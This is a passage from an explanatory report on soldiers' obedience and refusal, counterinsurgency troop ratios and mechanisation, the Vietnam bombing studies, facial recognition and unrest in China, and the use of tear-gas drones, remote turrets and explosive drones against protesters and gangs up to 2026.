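"Dominate" is a strong word for this, because if the chance of joining rose steadily with worse class rank between those two figures, roughly a third of the battalion came from the top half of their classes. Class rank also leaves most of the variation unexplained, since about nine in ten infantry officers at the bottom of their classes never served in the battalion. The records list the officers who joined, but not those who asked to join and were turned down, or those who joined and then avoided the worst tasks. The battalion also kidnapped people one at a time, which is different work from firing into a crowd.

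The study weakens the idea that a ruler needs fanatics or members of his own ethnic group to carry out repression. Argentina had no sharp ethnic divisions for the junta to exploit, and ordinary worries about promotion helped supply enough officers. Those worries give an officer a reason to obey that a crowd's friendly chants do little to change, though such chants can appeal to a conscript's sympathy.

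### American troops and unlawful orders

Refusal of orders became a topical issue in the United States in June 2025, when President Trump sent National Guard troops and marines to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. That month, Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty service members about unlawful orders and reported the results in *4 out of 5 US troops surveyed understand the duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025).

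Only 9 percent said they would obey any order. Another 9 percent didn't know and 2 percent wouldn't comment. The remaining 80 percent are the "four in five" in the title. When the researchers asked respondents how they would recognise an unlawful order, the most common example was harming civilians, which 26 percent mentioned without prompting.

These answers are good evidence that most respondents knew the rule, but much weaker evidence that they would act on it. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks a court martial, which may find that the order was lawful. Officers also rarely describe an order to clear a street as an order to harm civilians. An officer may say that the crowd is armed, and the soldier has seconds to decide whether to believe him.

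Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s suggest that people can greatly underestimate obedience. Psychiatrists he asked predicted that about one in a thousand people would follow an experimenter's instructions to give a stranger seemingly dangerous electric shocks up to the highest voltage. In a standard version of the experiment, 26 of 40 did. His subjects were civilians in a laboratory who could leave without punishment, so we can infer little about soldiers from the exact rate. But soldiers face more pressure to obey, which is a reason to read surveys like the Algerian and American ones as upper estimates of refusal.

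### Which reasons need a soldier at the scene

Better weapons can reduce the number of soldiers who have to face a crowd, or let soldiers stay farther away from it. How much this protects a ruler depends on why soldiers refuse orders.

Of the reasons soldiers defect, kinship with the crowd is the most closely tied to physical presence. People can talk to a conscript in a truck, give him water and show him that they resemble his family, as Beijing's residents did in May 1989. Yet the Algerian conscripts changed their answers after reading one sentence on a screen, so sympathy doesn't always require contact. An operator who controls a weapon from another city might still think of the crowd as his own people. But the ruler needs fewer operators than soldiers and can choose them from a favoured group.

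Distance reduces the fear of later punishment only if it makes the person who gave or carried out an order harder to identify. A court can try a general who signed an order in his office, just as it can try a private who fired a rifle.

Pay works at any distance from the crowd, but a smaller force is cheaper to pay well. A government with $20 million a month for bonuses can give 200,000 men $100 each or 1,000 men $20,000 each. The larger bonus might keep the loyalty of men who would find $100 insulting, provided they expect the government to last long enough to keep paying.

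People far from the street also come to believe that a regime is finished, through news, rumours and calls from other officers. This belief may even grow stronger with rank, since a general has more contacts and more to gain from joining the next government early. But a private at a barricade can see how large the crowd is and whether the unit beside him is still there.

Many of the defections in the forty endgames were decisions by commanders who were nowhere near the crowd, so moving soldiers out of the street would have removed at most one of their reasons for abandoning the ruler. Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that military leaders avoid giving orders that could split their forces. A commander who needs only a few handpicked operators has less reason to fear a split, and would be freer to decide based on his money, his legal risks and his guess about who will govern next.

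People deciding whether to protest also consider which soldiers they will face. *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* (Cebul and Grewal 2022) describes an experiment during the Hirak protests in which some Algerians were reminded that their army consisted largely of conscripts. Those people expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. People who say they are willing may not turn out, but if protesters come partly because they trust the soldiers not to shoot, replacing those soldiers could deter some people from protesting before any soldier is ordered to fire.

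## Statistics on armed rebellions: troop numbers and mechanised armies

Researchers have measured troop numbers and military technology far more directly in armed rebellions than in unarmed uprisings, because armies that fight guerrillas want to know how many soldiers to send and how to equip them. Findings about one kind of contest may not hold for the other, because guerrillas shoot back, hide among civilians and can keep fighting for years, while an unarmed crowd gathers in the open and the contest may be over in weeks.

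### How many troops a population requires

The best-known guide to the size of force needed to keep or restore order is 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. It goes back to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), which compared the numbers of soldiers and police in past operations of this kind. Quinlivan argued that the number of troops a government needs depends little on the number of guerrillas. Most of the troops guard villages, control movement and cut the guerrillas off from supporters, and that work grows with the population.

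The last column of the table applies each of his ratios to a city of 10 million people.

| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Equivalent for a city of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| US occupation police in Germany after 1945 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Ordinary policing in the United States, 1990s | 2.3 | 23,000 |
| Indian campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab, 1990s | 5.7 | 57,000 |
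| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 66,000 |
| British campaign against communist guerrillas in Malaya, 1952 | About 20 | 200,000 |
| British forces and police in Northern Ireland | About 20 | 200,000 |

Quinlivan presented these cases as illustrations in 1995, and 20 per 1,000 was the ratio in two of them. It became a rule of thumb later, through his 2003 update and the 2006 American counterinsurgency manual, which described it as the usual minimum. Quinlivan also warned that enough troops do not guarantee success.

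The ratio depends heavily on who is counted. Malaya also had a part-time Home Guard of 210,000, not all of them armed or active, and including them would raise the ratio to about 58 per 1,000 people. Shifts matter too. If 200,000 personnel in a city of 10 million work in three shifts, about 67,000 are on duty at any time, or fewer than 7 per 1,000.

The rule predicts the outcomes of unarmed uprisings poorly. All eight governments in the comparison of uprisings since 2011 had fewer than 20 per 1,000 by the available, partly incomplete counts, yet four of them withstood unarmed protest. The tsar had 75 per 1,000 in Petrograd but lost the city in days.

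### Is there a threshold?

In *Manpower and Counterinsurgency: Empirical Foundations for Theory and Doctrine* (2011), Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule on 171 campaigns against armed rebellions since the First World War. He found little reliable support for any threshold, including 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. No measure of force size consistently predicted outcomes better than the others, and force size was only one of many influences on who won.

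Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, reviewed several studies and concluded that they generally agree that more troops go with better outcomes. A regression for the US military estimated a 50 percent chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and 75 percent at 40. Interpolating between those figures gives roughly 55 percent at the recommended ratio of 20, so reaching that ratio brings no sudden improvement. In a city of 10 million, raising the chance from 50 to 75 percent would take another 240,000 personnel.

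The Dupuy Institute, an American military research organisation, analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War. It found that outcomes correlated closely with the number of government troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won, though some won with far fewer.

This result may reflect weak insurgencies more than strong armies, so it may not really contradict Quinlivan. Suppose a government has 50,000 troops however many rebels it faces. Its ratio is 25 to 1 against 2,000 guerrillas, but only 2.5 to 1 against 20,000. It will probably win the first war more easily because few people have joined the rebels. A successful campaign also raises the ratio as guerrillas die or surrender, so it depends partly on when the forces are counted.

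Governments also choose how many troops to send. The statistics will understate how much extra soldiers help if governments send more to the hardest wars, and overstate it if only rich and determined governments can send many. The studies support the claim that adding troops improves a government's odds, but they don't establish a number at which it is safe.

### Mechanised armies and the loss of information

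The most direct evidence on technology comes from *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009), which uses data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. States won roughly four in five of these wars before the First World War but only about two in five afterwards, even though their armies acquired trucks, tanks and aircraft over the same period.

Lyall and Wilson argued that mechanisation was the main reason for the decline. Nineteenth-century soldiers walked through the countryside and often took their food from it, which could be brutal for the inhabitants but brought soldiers into constant contact with them. A mechanised army gets fuel and food from its own bases, and its soldiers pass through villages inside vehicles, so they learn less about who lives there, who has recently arrived and who is afraid of whom.

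An army without local knowledge has trouble telling insurgents from everyone else. It also can't reward people who cooperate or punish only those who help the rebels. Soldiers who can't find the man who planted a bomb may detain every man in the village, and some of those men may join the insurgency after their release.

Lyall and Wilson measured an army's mechanisation by its number of soldiers per vehicle. The more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Occupying powers and states whose opponents had outside support were also more likely to lose. Rough terrain, a popular explanation for guerrilla victories, made no clear difference.

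The measure describes a country's whole army, but an army can own thousands of tanks and leave most of them in barracks during a guerrilla war. The historical trend is also hard to interpret because much else changed after 1918. Automatic rifles became cheap, colonial peoples organised national movements, and superpowers began to arm each other's enemies. Controls for outside support and occupation deal with part of this, but no regression can cleanly separate the effect of vehicles from the effects of everything else that distinguishes a modern army from a Victorian one.

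### Two American divisions in Iraq

Lyall and Wilson also compared two US Army divisions in the Iraq War. In 2003 and 2004 the 4th Infantry Division, which had many tanks and other armoured vehicles, occupied the area around Tikrit. The 101st Airborne Division, a lighter force that moved by helicopter and patrolled largely on foot, occupied the area around Mosul. The 101st got to know the population better and used force more selectively, while the 4th relied more on large sweeps and mass detentions and faced more violence.

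The comparison controls for the country, the period and the army's national traditions, but other differences remain. Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region, so its inhabitants had lost more from his fall. The 101st's commander, David Petraeus, was unusually interested in local government and reconstruction, and might have run a heavy division in much the same way. In early 2004 a much smaller force replaced the 101st, and that November insurgents overran much of Mosul. Either good relations with the population ended when the troops who had built them left, or too few soldiers remained to protect anyone who cooperated.

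Later work on mechanisation has produced mixed results. Caverley and Sechser's *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (2017) supports the pessimistic view, linking mechanised forces to longer wars. Mehrl's *Rage and the Machines?* (2023) used new data for 1989 to 2016 and found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed. If soldiers in vehicles can't tell insurgents from bystanders, they should kill more bystanders, so Mehrl's result counts against Lyall and Wilson's explanation. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because armour might, for instance, also make soldiers less frightened and slower to shoot, which would cancel out the effect of poor information.

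In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, Van Wie describes research with Jacob Walden that used the rotation of American and British units through Iraq to study how differences in equipment affected local conflict. The rotation meant they didn't have to rely on a single pair of divisions. They concluded that analysts should judge an army's vehicles together with how its commanders use them. For example, soldiers who drive to a village can get out and talk to people, or stay in their vehicles and leave.

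None of these studies repeats the original analysis, so they qualify it more than they refute it. There is reasonable evidence that heavy equipment does not reliably help a state against guerrillas. The stronger claim, that mechanisation caused the long decline in states' success, is still in doubt.

### Bombing by rounded numbers in Vietnam

Armies tend to bomb places where the enemy is already strong, so finding more insurgents in bombed villages is weak evidence that bombing strengthens an insurgency. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) avoided this problem by using a quirk of American record-keeping in South Vietnam, where the United States was fighting the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency.

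American officials collected answers to 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. A computer combined the answers into a security score between 1 and 5 and printed it rounded to the nearest whole number. A hamlet that scored 3.49 came out as a 3, while a practically identical one that scored 3.51 came out as a 4. Planners used the printed scores as one factor in choosing targets, and hamlets just below a cutoff were significantly more likely to be bombed than those just above it.

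Dell and Querubin used whether a hamlet's score fell just above or below a rounding cutoff as an instrument for bombing. They assumed that the rounding affected hamlets only through air strikes. They found no sign that officials systematically used the score to decide where to send ground troops or other resources, and hamlets on either side of the cutoffs had been similar beforehand. In a 1969 pilot, officials computed the scores but did not distribute them, and the cutoffs made no difference to later outcomes.

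The estimates below compare a place with no air strikes during the study period to one with the average amount of bombing.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collected taxes | −25 |
| Access to primary school | −16 |
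| Participation in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

These effects are large, given that only 38 percent of the observations in the sample had a village guerrilla squad. Bombing also made further strikes more likely, because the damage to security lowered the hamlet's next score. Dell and Querubin found few effects on neighbouring areas, and most of those were in the same direction, so the guerrillas had not simply moved from one village to another.

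Qualitative accounts suggest that the bombs often missed insurgents, who were hard to find, and hit civilians, whose anger helped the Viet Cong recruit. The statistics fit that explanation but do not test it directly. They apply best to hamlets where the rounded score could change the decision about whether to bomb. Planners would have bombed some places regardless of the score, and the effects there may have been different.

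The article also examines contact with civilians by comparing hamlets on either side of a boundary between regions commanded by the US Marines and the US Army. The Marines put small groups of soldiers in villages and ran development projects, while the Army relied on heavy firepower and search-and-destroy raids. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their inhabitants thought better of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. Other differences between the two services might explain some of this, so the evidence is weaker than that from the rounding.

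Indiscriminate force does not always have these results. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya by Lyall, who also co-wrote the work on mechanisation. Russian soldiers there, many of them drunk, shelled villages at random intervals, so the choice of villages was close to random. Insurgent attacks fell substantially in the shelled villages. Other researchers found that civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgents were followed by more insurgent violence in Afghanistan, but not in Iraq. The Vietnamese result is among the most credible in this field, but it comes from only one war.

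### What applies to unarmed uprisings

South Vietnam had a very large technological advantage because of the United States, which dropped about 500 pounds of explosives per inhabitant, and enough American pilots obeyed orders to carry out the bombing. Under all three positions on weapons and obedience, a state with both advantages should survive, but the government's control weakened where the bombs fell. The government fell in 1975, two years after American forces left, to a North Vietnamese army that also had tanks. Its fall is therefore poor evidence about guerrillas, but the effects in the hamlets show that obedient soldiers with superior weapons can weaken their own side's position.

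Governments facing unarmed uprisings also need to identify their opponents, but at a later stage than in armed rebellions. They can find 100,000 people in a square without informers. Once the crowd goes home, they need informers to learn who organised the march, who is collecting money for the strikers and where the protesters will meet next. Armoured vehicles are of little use for this in a city, as they were in Iraqi villages.

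Indiscriminate force is probably less likely to backfire against unarmed protesters than against armed rebels. Stathis Kalyvas argued in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that such force backfires because people can't make themselves safe by obeying. If bombs may kill a villager who stays at home, joining the guerrillas may add little to his risk and even give him some protection. When a government fires on a demonstration, people are usually safer indoors, because the shooting is indiscriminate only among the marchers. This may be one reason massacres can clear streets quickly, as in Beijing and Iran, although bombing often failed to pacify villages. The difference shrinks if police start dragging people out of their homes at random, or if armed groups are ready to take in the survivors, as they were in Syria and Myanmar.

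Armoured vehicles separate soldiers from civilians. In a guerrilla war this deprives an army of information, because soldiers who talk to villagers might learn something useful. A commander facing a crowd may want to keep soldiers and civilians apart, as in Beijing in May 1989, because the separation may help to keep the soldiers obedient.

Many of the wars in these datasets also involved foreign armies, which could go home. A U.S. Army article on force requirements cites France in Algeria and Portugal in Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau as cases where the colonial power won militarily but eventually conceded independence. A dictator facing a crowd in his own capital may have nowhere to go except exile or prison, so he is likely to accept losses that a foreign government would not. Lyall and Wilson's finding that occupiers lose more often is consistent with this difference.

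Distance also limits how many soldiers a foreign power can keep in the field. If a fraction *f* of an army is deployed at any time on tours of length *t*, each unit gets

*t* × (1 − *f*) / *f*

at home between tours. With a third of the army deployed for six months at a time, that is twelve months in which to rest and retrain. Quinlivan estimated that keeping 10 soldiers per 1,000 people in a single city of one million could take about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. A government facing protests at home can put nearly everyone on duty for two weeks and let them rest afterwards, which may be long enough.

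### Whether surveillance solves the information problem

Cheap cameras, phone records and drones could give a mechanised army back some of the information it loses by staying in its vehicles, but the Americans in Vietnam had answers to 169 questions about each hamlet and still did not know which inhabitants were Viet Cong. Dell and Querubin accept that targeting has improved significantly since then, but note that insurgents have responded by hiding more closely among civilians. They cite a count in which civilians made up 25 percent of those killed by US drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004.

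Rare targets are hard to pick out even with very accurate tools. Suppose that 10,000 of a city's 10 million inhabitants organise against the government, and that a surveillance system correctly flags 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 9,900 organisers and 99,900 other people, so only 9 percent of those on the list are organisers. An army that killed everyone on the list would mostly kill bystanders, and might provoke the same reaction as in the Vietnamese hamlets.

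A police force could still find the list very useful, because it cuts the number of people to investigate from 10 million to about 110,000, and officers can question them, search their phones and release most of them. The usefulness of surveillance therefore depends on whether the state uses it to choose people to investigate or targets to bomb, and on how many innocent people the state is willing to arrest.

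Surveillance should work better against protesters than against guerrillas, because protesters act in public. A photograph or a phone's location can show that someone was in the square, but a neighbour who feeds a guerrilla looks much like one who doesn't. Photographs and location records don't show whether someone came to lead the march, watch it or look for a missing son. Governments have often relied on informers to find that out, which still depends on people being willing to talk.

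## Drones, remote weapons and surveillance already used on civilians

Governments already use technology that reduces or changes their need for personnel on the street. News reports often call surveillance systems, remotely operated weapons and autonomous weapons "AI" or "drones", although these technologies require very different numbers of people.

| System | Type | Targets | People still needed | Effect on staffing |
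|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, China | Surveillance | The public | Analysts, police to make arrests | Fewer new police hires |
| Tear-gas drones, Gaza fence, 2018 | Remotely operated | Demonstrators | Border Police operators | Added to soldiers with rifles |
| Turret, Hebron, 2022 | Remotely operated | People at a checkpoint | Soldiers off site | Moved some soldiers out of reach |
| Tear-gas drones, India, 2024 and 2026 | Remotely operated | Marchers | Operators nearby | Added to riot police |
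| Explosive drones, Haiti, since 2025 | Remotely operated | Armed gangs; bystanders also died | Police and contractors, number unknown | Stood in for some ground assaults |
| Tear-gas drones, Albania, 2026 | Remotely operated | Demonstrators | Police, number unknown | Added to riot police |

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether surveillance reduces unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 local incidents between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. It identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition software. The data are quarterly for each prefecture, the level of government below the province.

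When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of facial recognition in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works, because a simple comparison would show the most facial recognition where there was the most unrest.

The four economists got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest and which no police department controls. They took 18 weather measurements and let a statistical procedure choose the combinations that best predicted unrest, allowing for whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Then they tested whether weather that favours unrest had less effect in prefectures that already owned more facial recognition. In simplified form, their model is

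*U* = *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*W* + *b*₃(*W* × *A*) + controls

Here *U* is unrest in a prefecture in one quarter, *A* is the facial recognition its public security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and *W* is how strongly the weather favoured unrest, all measured in standard deviations. If the technology suppresses unrest, *b*₃ should be negative.

They estimated *b*₂ at 0.92 and *b*₃ at −0.23, so a one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition cut the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. The estimate of *b*₃ is significant only at the 10 percent level, but with all the controls it is −0.27 and significant at the 5 percent level. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect, which is evidence against the explanation that well-run prefectures buy more technology and also have less unrest.

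High-resolution cameras did not reduce unrest by themselves, but combining them with facial recognition had a larger effect than facial recognition alone. Beraja and colleagues say the combination halved the effect of favourable weather on unrest, though their coefficients imply a cut of about 60 percent. But the same regression links large combined stocks to more unrest when the weather is average, and to less unrest only when the weather is at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to unrest than usual. Governments probably buy more equipment for places prone to unrest, which would mean that using weather in the analysis did not remove every difference between prefectures that bought a lot and those that bought little.

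Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats, though the results are similar for each category. The data come from news reports, so a prefecture that became better at silencing reporters would look calmer than it was. The economists argue, however, that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They also caution that their findings do not mean that AI is the main source of China's political stability. Local disputes are much smaller than a maximalist campaign, and China had no such nationwide campaign in those years.

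Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. Among the systems in the table, this is the best evidence of machines replacing people in a security force. But the jobs that disappeared were probably patrol jobs, and it doesn't follow that a government could do without armed units if a large crowd gathered.

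### Stopping a crowd before it forms

Facial recognition can help police find people at home, at work or on their way to a march. Granovetter's threshold model shows why a few early arrests may be enough to prevent a protest. Suppose that each of 100 people will join only after a certain number of others have, and that these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. If police detain the ten people with the lowest thresholds the night before, everyone left is waiting for at least ten others, and nobody comes. A few dozen officers could make those arrests without shooting anyone.

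A photograph of someone at last month's march is a fair guide to how readily that person will join another protest, which police can't observe directly. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. Officers stopped some of them in the Moscow metro before they reached a demonstration.

When surveillance and arrests prevent a mass protest, the army receives no order to fire, so nobody learns whether it would have obeyed. A ruler could survive this way for years even if only a very small share of his soldiers were loyal. He would still depend on the officers who watch the screens and make the arrests, but they have an easier task than soldiers facing 100,000 people, and they can do it out of public view.

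Surveillance does not always deter people from protesting. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that let police use facial recognition to identify and fine people at banned events, including Budapest's Pride march. Organisers estimated that between 100,000 and 200,000 people came in June, a record, and the police later said they would not fine participants. A fine is a mild threat compared with prison, and some people may have marched because the law annoyed them. In China, crowds protested against Covid restrictions in more than a dozen cities in November 2022. Police then used phone data and cameras to trace participants, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

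Drones can also be used only for surveillance. In June 2025 the US border agency flew unarmed MQ-9 drones, a type the American military uses for air strikes, over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The drones gave officers a better view but could not be used to clear the streets.

### Tear gas from the air

Israeli forces began dropping tear gas from drones on Palestinians at the Gaza fence in March 2018. An army spokesman said the Border Police, not soldiers, had operated the drone, according to DroneDJ's *Israel is using drones to drop tear gas on Gaza protesters* (2018). A police spokesman told Channels TV that it was meant to keep protesters out of certain areas near the border. At one Friday demonstration, a drone dropped about ten canisters from 10 to 20 metres up, according to CTech's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters*. This was very little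 gas for protests that drew tens of thousands of people, some of whom, the army said, threw stones and petrol bombs.

Soldiers with rifles remained the main force at the fence. INCLO, a network of civil liberties groups, and the medical organisation Physicians for Human Rights report that live ammunition killed about 200 protesters. They also report that a drone gassed a tent of women and children about 500 metres inside Gaza, and that a UN inquiry found that another drone had dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital. Drones let the police reach people far behind the front of the crowd, including some who were not protesting. Israeli police first used them against Israeli citizens in 2022, at protests in the Negev desert.

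In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on protesting farmers. The drones came from a state-owned company and were designed for surveying land and monitoring crops, according to The Hindu's *Haryana Police is first force to use drones for tear gas*. An official told the newspaper that people sometimes throw back canisters fired from hand-held launchers, injuring police.

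On 15 August 2026, police in the nearby city of Chandigarh used the same method on marchers from a Sikh protest movement, some of whom carried swords. One drone dropped tear gas, another filmed, and a third carried a loudspeaker that police used to negotiate. The operator stood at a distance, within sight of the crowd. Hindustan Times' *Faced with swords, Chandigarh police use drones to drop tear gas shells* reports that police used 100 tear-gas shells that day and threw most of them by hand. Police still needed officers at the barricades, and stones injured at least eight officers.

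Police in Albania's capital, Tirana, also appear to have dropped tear gas from drones on 28 November 2026, during a demonstration against Prime Minister Edi Rama almost six months into the protests. Videos show gas falling from drones, although UNN's *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026) noted that officials had not confirmed it. When an opposition member of a parliamentary committee asked about gas-dropping drones at a protest in Tirana, the police chief replied that partner police forces had donated the drones, but he did not mention gas (Albeu's *New equipment for dispersing protesters*). Protesters brought down at least one drone and destroyed it in the street, according to Kosmo's *Polizei setzt Tränengas-Drohnen ein* (2026), and the police also needed water cannon and rubber bullets.

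These cases provide little evidence about obedience, because security forces split over orders to kill, and police seldom refuse to use tear gas.

### Remote guns at checkpoints and fences

In 2022 the Israeli army mounted a remotely controlled turret above a checkpoint in Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank where protesters and soldiers often clash. It could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, and the army said its trial did not include live ammunition (VICE's *Israel deploys AI powered turret in the West Bank*). The maker, Smart Shooter, sells software that tracks a target and helps the shooter hit it. Soldiers controlled the turret from elsewhere, according to Israel National News, although headlines described it as AI-powered.

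A turret like this protects soldiers from stones and lets them shoot at people without facing them. But it covers only the area visible from one spot, and it cannot search a bag or arrest anyone. The army has also put a remote-controlled device that sprays foul-smelling water on the separation wall in Bethlehem. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army installs new, remote-controlled weapon atop separation wall* notes that army spokesmen disagreed about whether the device could also fire tear gas.

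Israel has had machine guns along the Gaza fence for more than a decade that soldiers fire remotely from control rooms. On 7 October 2023, Hamas attackers used small drones to knock out many of the guns, cameras and communication towers, then broke through a border with few soldiers nearby. An unarmed crowd could not easily have done this, but the attack showed that a force that relies on remote weapons can lose many of them at once when the links between operators and weapons fail.

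### Explosive drones in Haiti

Since March 2025, Haitian security forces have flown small four-rotor drones strapped with explosives against criminal gangs in the capital, Port-au-Prince. The gangs have rifles and organised units, so they are not an unarmed population, but they operate in crowded neighbourhoods.

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 deaths in 141 drone operations in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, or about nine per operation. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who apparently had no ties to the gangs (Hürriyet Daily News' *Civilians killed by Haiti gov't drone strikes* (2026)). The pace was rising, with 57 of the operations carried out after the start of November 2025, and the deadliest operation killed 57 people, according to an Associated Press report in the Taipei Times (2026).

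The United Nations also counted 60 deaths among people without gang ties over almost the same period, but the match is partly a coincidence because its figure includes helicopter operations. The dead were 47 adults and 13 children. Four of the children were killed in September 2025 while playing in a street, when drones attacked a nearby party attended by gang members, according to a UN report quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026).

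By these figures, about 5 percent of the dead were bystanders, but this depends on how investigators decide who belonged to a gang, which is difficult for someone killed at a gang leader's party. Later UN figures for civilian casualties from explosive drones are lower. ABC Color's *Más de 1.400 personas fueron asesinadas en Haití entre abril y junio* (2026) reports that nine people without gang ties were killed or injured in such operations between April and June 2026. At least four were killed and ten injured between July and September, when people without gang ties made up more than 16 percent of the victims of all security operations (Africa Global Village's *Haiti*). Bystanders may therefore have made up a smaller share of the victims of drones than of police on the ground, though different organisations counted the two groups at different times.

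Nobody has published how many people operate the drones. The Haitian government hired Vectus Global, a company belonging to Erik Prince, founder of the American security firm Blackwater, and the US State Department licensed its work in Haiti (JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* (2026)). Amnesty International cites press reports of a plan to recruit up to 150 foreign fighters, and has asked the authorities to clarify who is operating the drones and under what law (Amnesty International's *Haiti*). Two policemen died in August 2025 when a drone accidentally exploded at their base, according to Chronicle.lu's *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026).

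The drones let a weak police force attack neighbourhoods it could not safely enter, but did not let it hold them. In March 2026, after a year of strikes, gangs still controlled about 90 percent of the capital, and later that year gang members gradually returned to two districts from which security operations had driven them. One would expect this from Quinlivan's argument about troop numbers, since controlling a place mostly means staying in it.

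A government whose own forces are disloyal can also hire foreign contractors, who have no relatives in the neighbourhoods they attack and can go home afterwards. The evidence that Haiti's government needed contractors for this reason is weak. Many Haitian police officers have lost colleagues to the gangs, and there are no known reports of officers refusing to attack gang members.

### No confirmed autonomous attack on a crowd

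As far as anyone has shown, a person decided when to drop or fire in every weapon case above. There seems to have been no confirmed case of an autonomous weapon attacking an unarmed crowd by the end of November 2026. Such an attack could have gone unrecognized, because a video of a drone attack does not show who or what chose the target.

The nearest well-known case involved soldiers. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Libyan government forces had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating troops in 2020. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had done so. In Ukraine, both sides now use drones whose software steers the last few hundred metres after an operator has picked the target. These drones can reach their targets despite jamming, but they aren't autonomous weapons by the definition used here, because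 a person still chooses the target.

### Whether distance weakens refusal

Milgram also found that participants obeyed more often when they were farther from the supposed victim. When the victim was in another room, 26 of 40 participants obeyed to the end. When he was in the same room, 16 did, and when the participant had to press his hand onto a metal plate, 12 did. Obedience fell when the experimenter was farther away. When he gave his orders by telephone, only nine of 40 obeyed to the end. When participants did a secondary task while somebody else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued to the end.

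Most drone crews are physically far from their victims and close to their superiors, and they divide the work between a pilot, a camera operator and analysts. These conditions should make obedience more likely if Milgram's results apply to soldiers, which is uncertain. But through the camera, a drone operator may watch a man for days and then see his body, whereas an artillery crew may never see the people it kills.

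Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and reported in 2014 that 4.3 percent had symptoms meeting the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. This was lower than the 10 to 18 percent they cited for troops returning from deployment. It was higher than the rate of below 1 percent in the operators' medical records, possibly because operators hide symptoms from doctors who can take them off duty. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared mental health diagnoses among 709 drone pilots and more than 5,000 pilots of crewed aircraft, and found no significant difference after adjusting for age, experience and other factors.

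Psychologists call the lasting distress of having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs *moral injury*. Some former drone operators have described it in interviews. But operators usually feel this distress after they have obeyed orders, so it is poor evidence that they will refuse them. It might make them quit. The US Air Force has had to pay large bonuses to keep drone pilots, though long shifts and poor promotion prospects also drove people away.

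Evidence from recent wars shows that drone operators will kill civilians they can see clearly. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, killing almost 150 people in less than a year. Many of the victims were walking, cycling or driving. The same year, seven Israeli soldiers and officers told the website Local Call that troops in Gaza had used small drones to drop grenades on Palestinians, including unarmed people, to keep them out of certain areas.

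Other people who worked at a distance from their targets have also refused to take part. In 2003, 27 Israeli air force pilots, some of them no longer on active duty, said they would not take part in air strikes on Palestinian population centres. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, refused to help spy on Palestinians in the occupied territories. Both groups were small, and neither stopped the work it objected to. Still, the reservists' letter is evidence that even surveillance depends on people who may refuse to carry it out.

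In nearly all these cases, the people at the controls regarded their targets as foreigners or enemies. The Philippine pilots who declined to attack the rebel camp in 1986 were also some distance from the crowd, but the people below were their compatriots. No study seems to have observed drone operators ordered to kill unarmed protesters in their own country, so nobody knows how much less likely they would be to refuse than soldiers facing the crowd. Distance would probably also make a refusal harder for others to copy, because soldiers in a line can see a comrade lower his rifle, while an operator who hands over the controls in a closed room may influence only the few people beside him.

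### Military robots in 2026

The war in Ukraine is by far the largest test of ground robots. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the north-east, with dozens of ground and air robots and no infantry. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to supply the army with 15,000 ground robots in 2025. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. These claims come from a government that wants to sell its weapons abroad, but journalists have seen enough of the robots at work to leave little doubt that they are now routine equipment.

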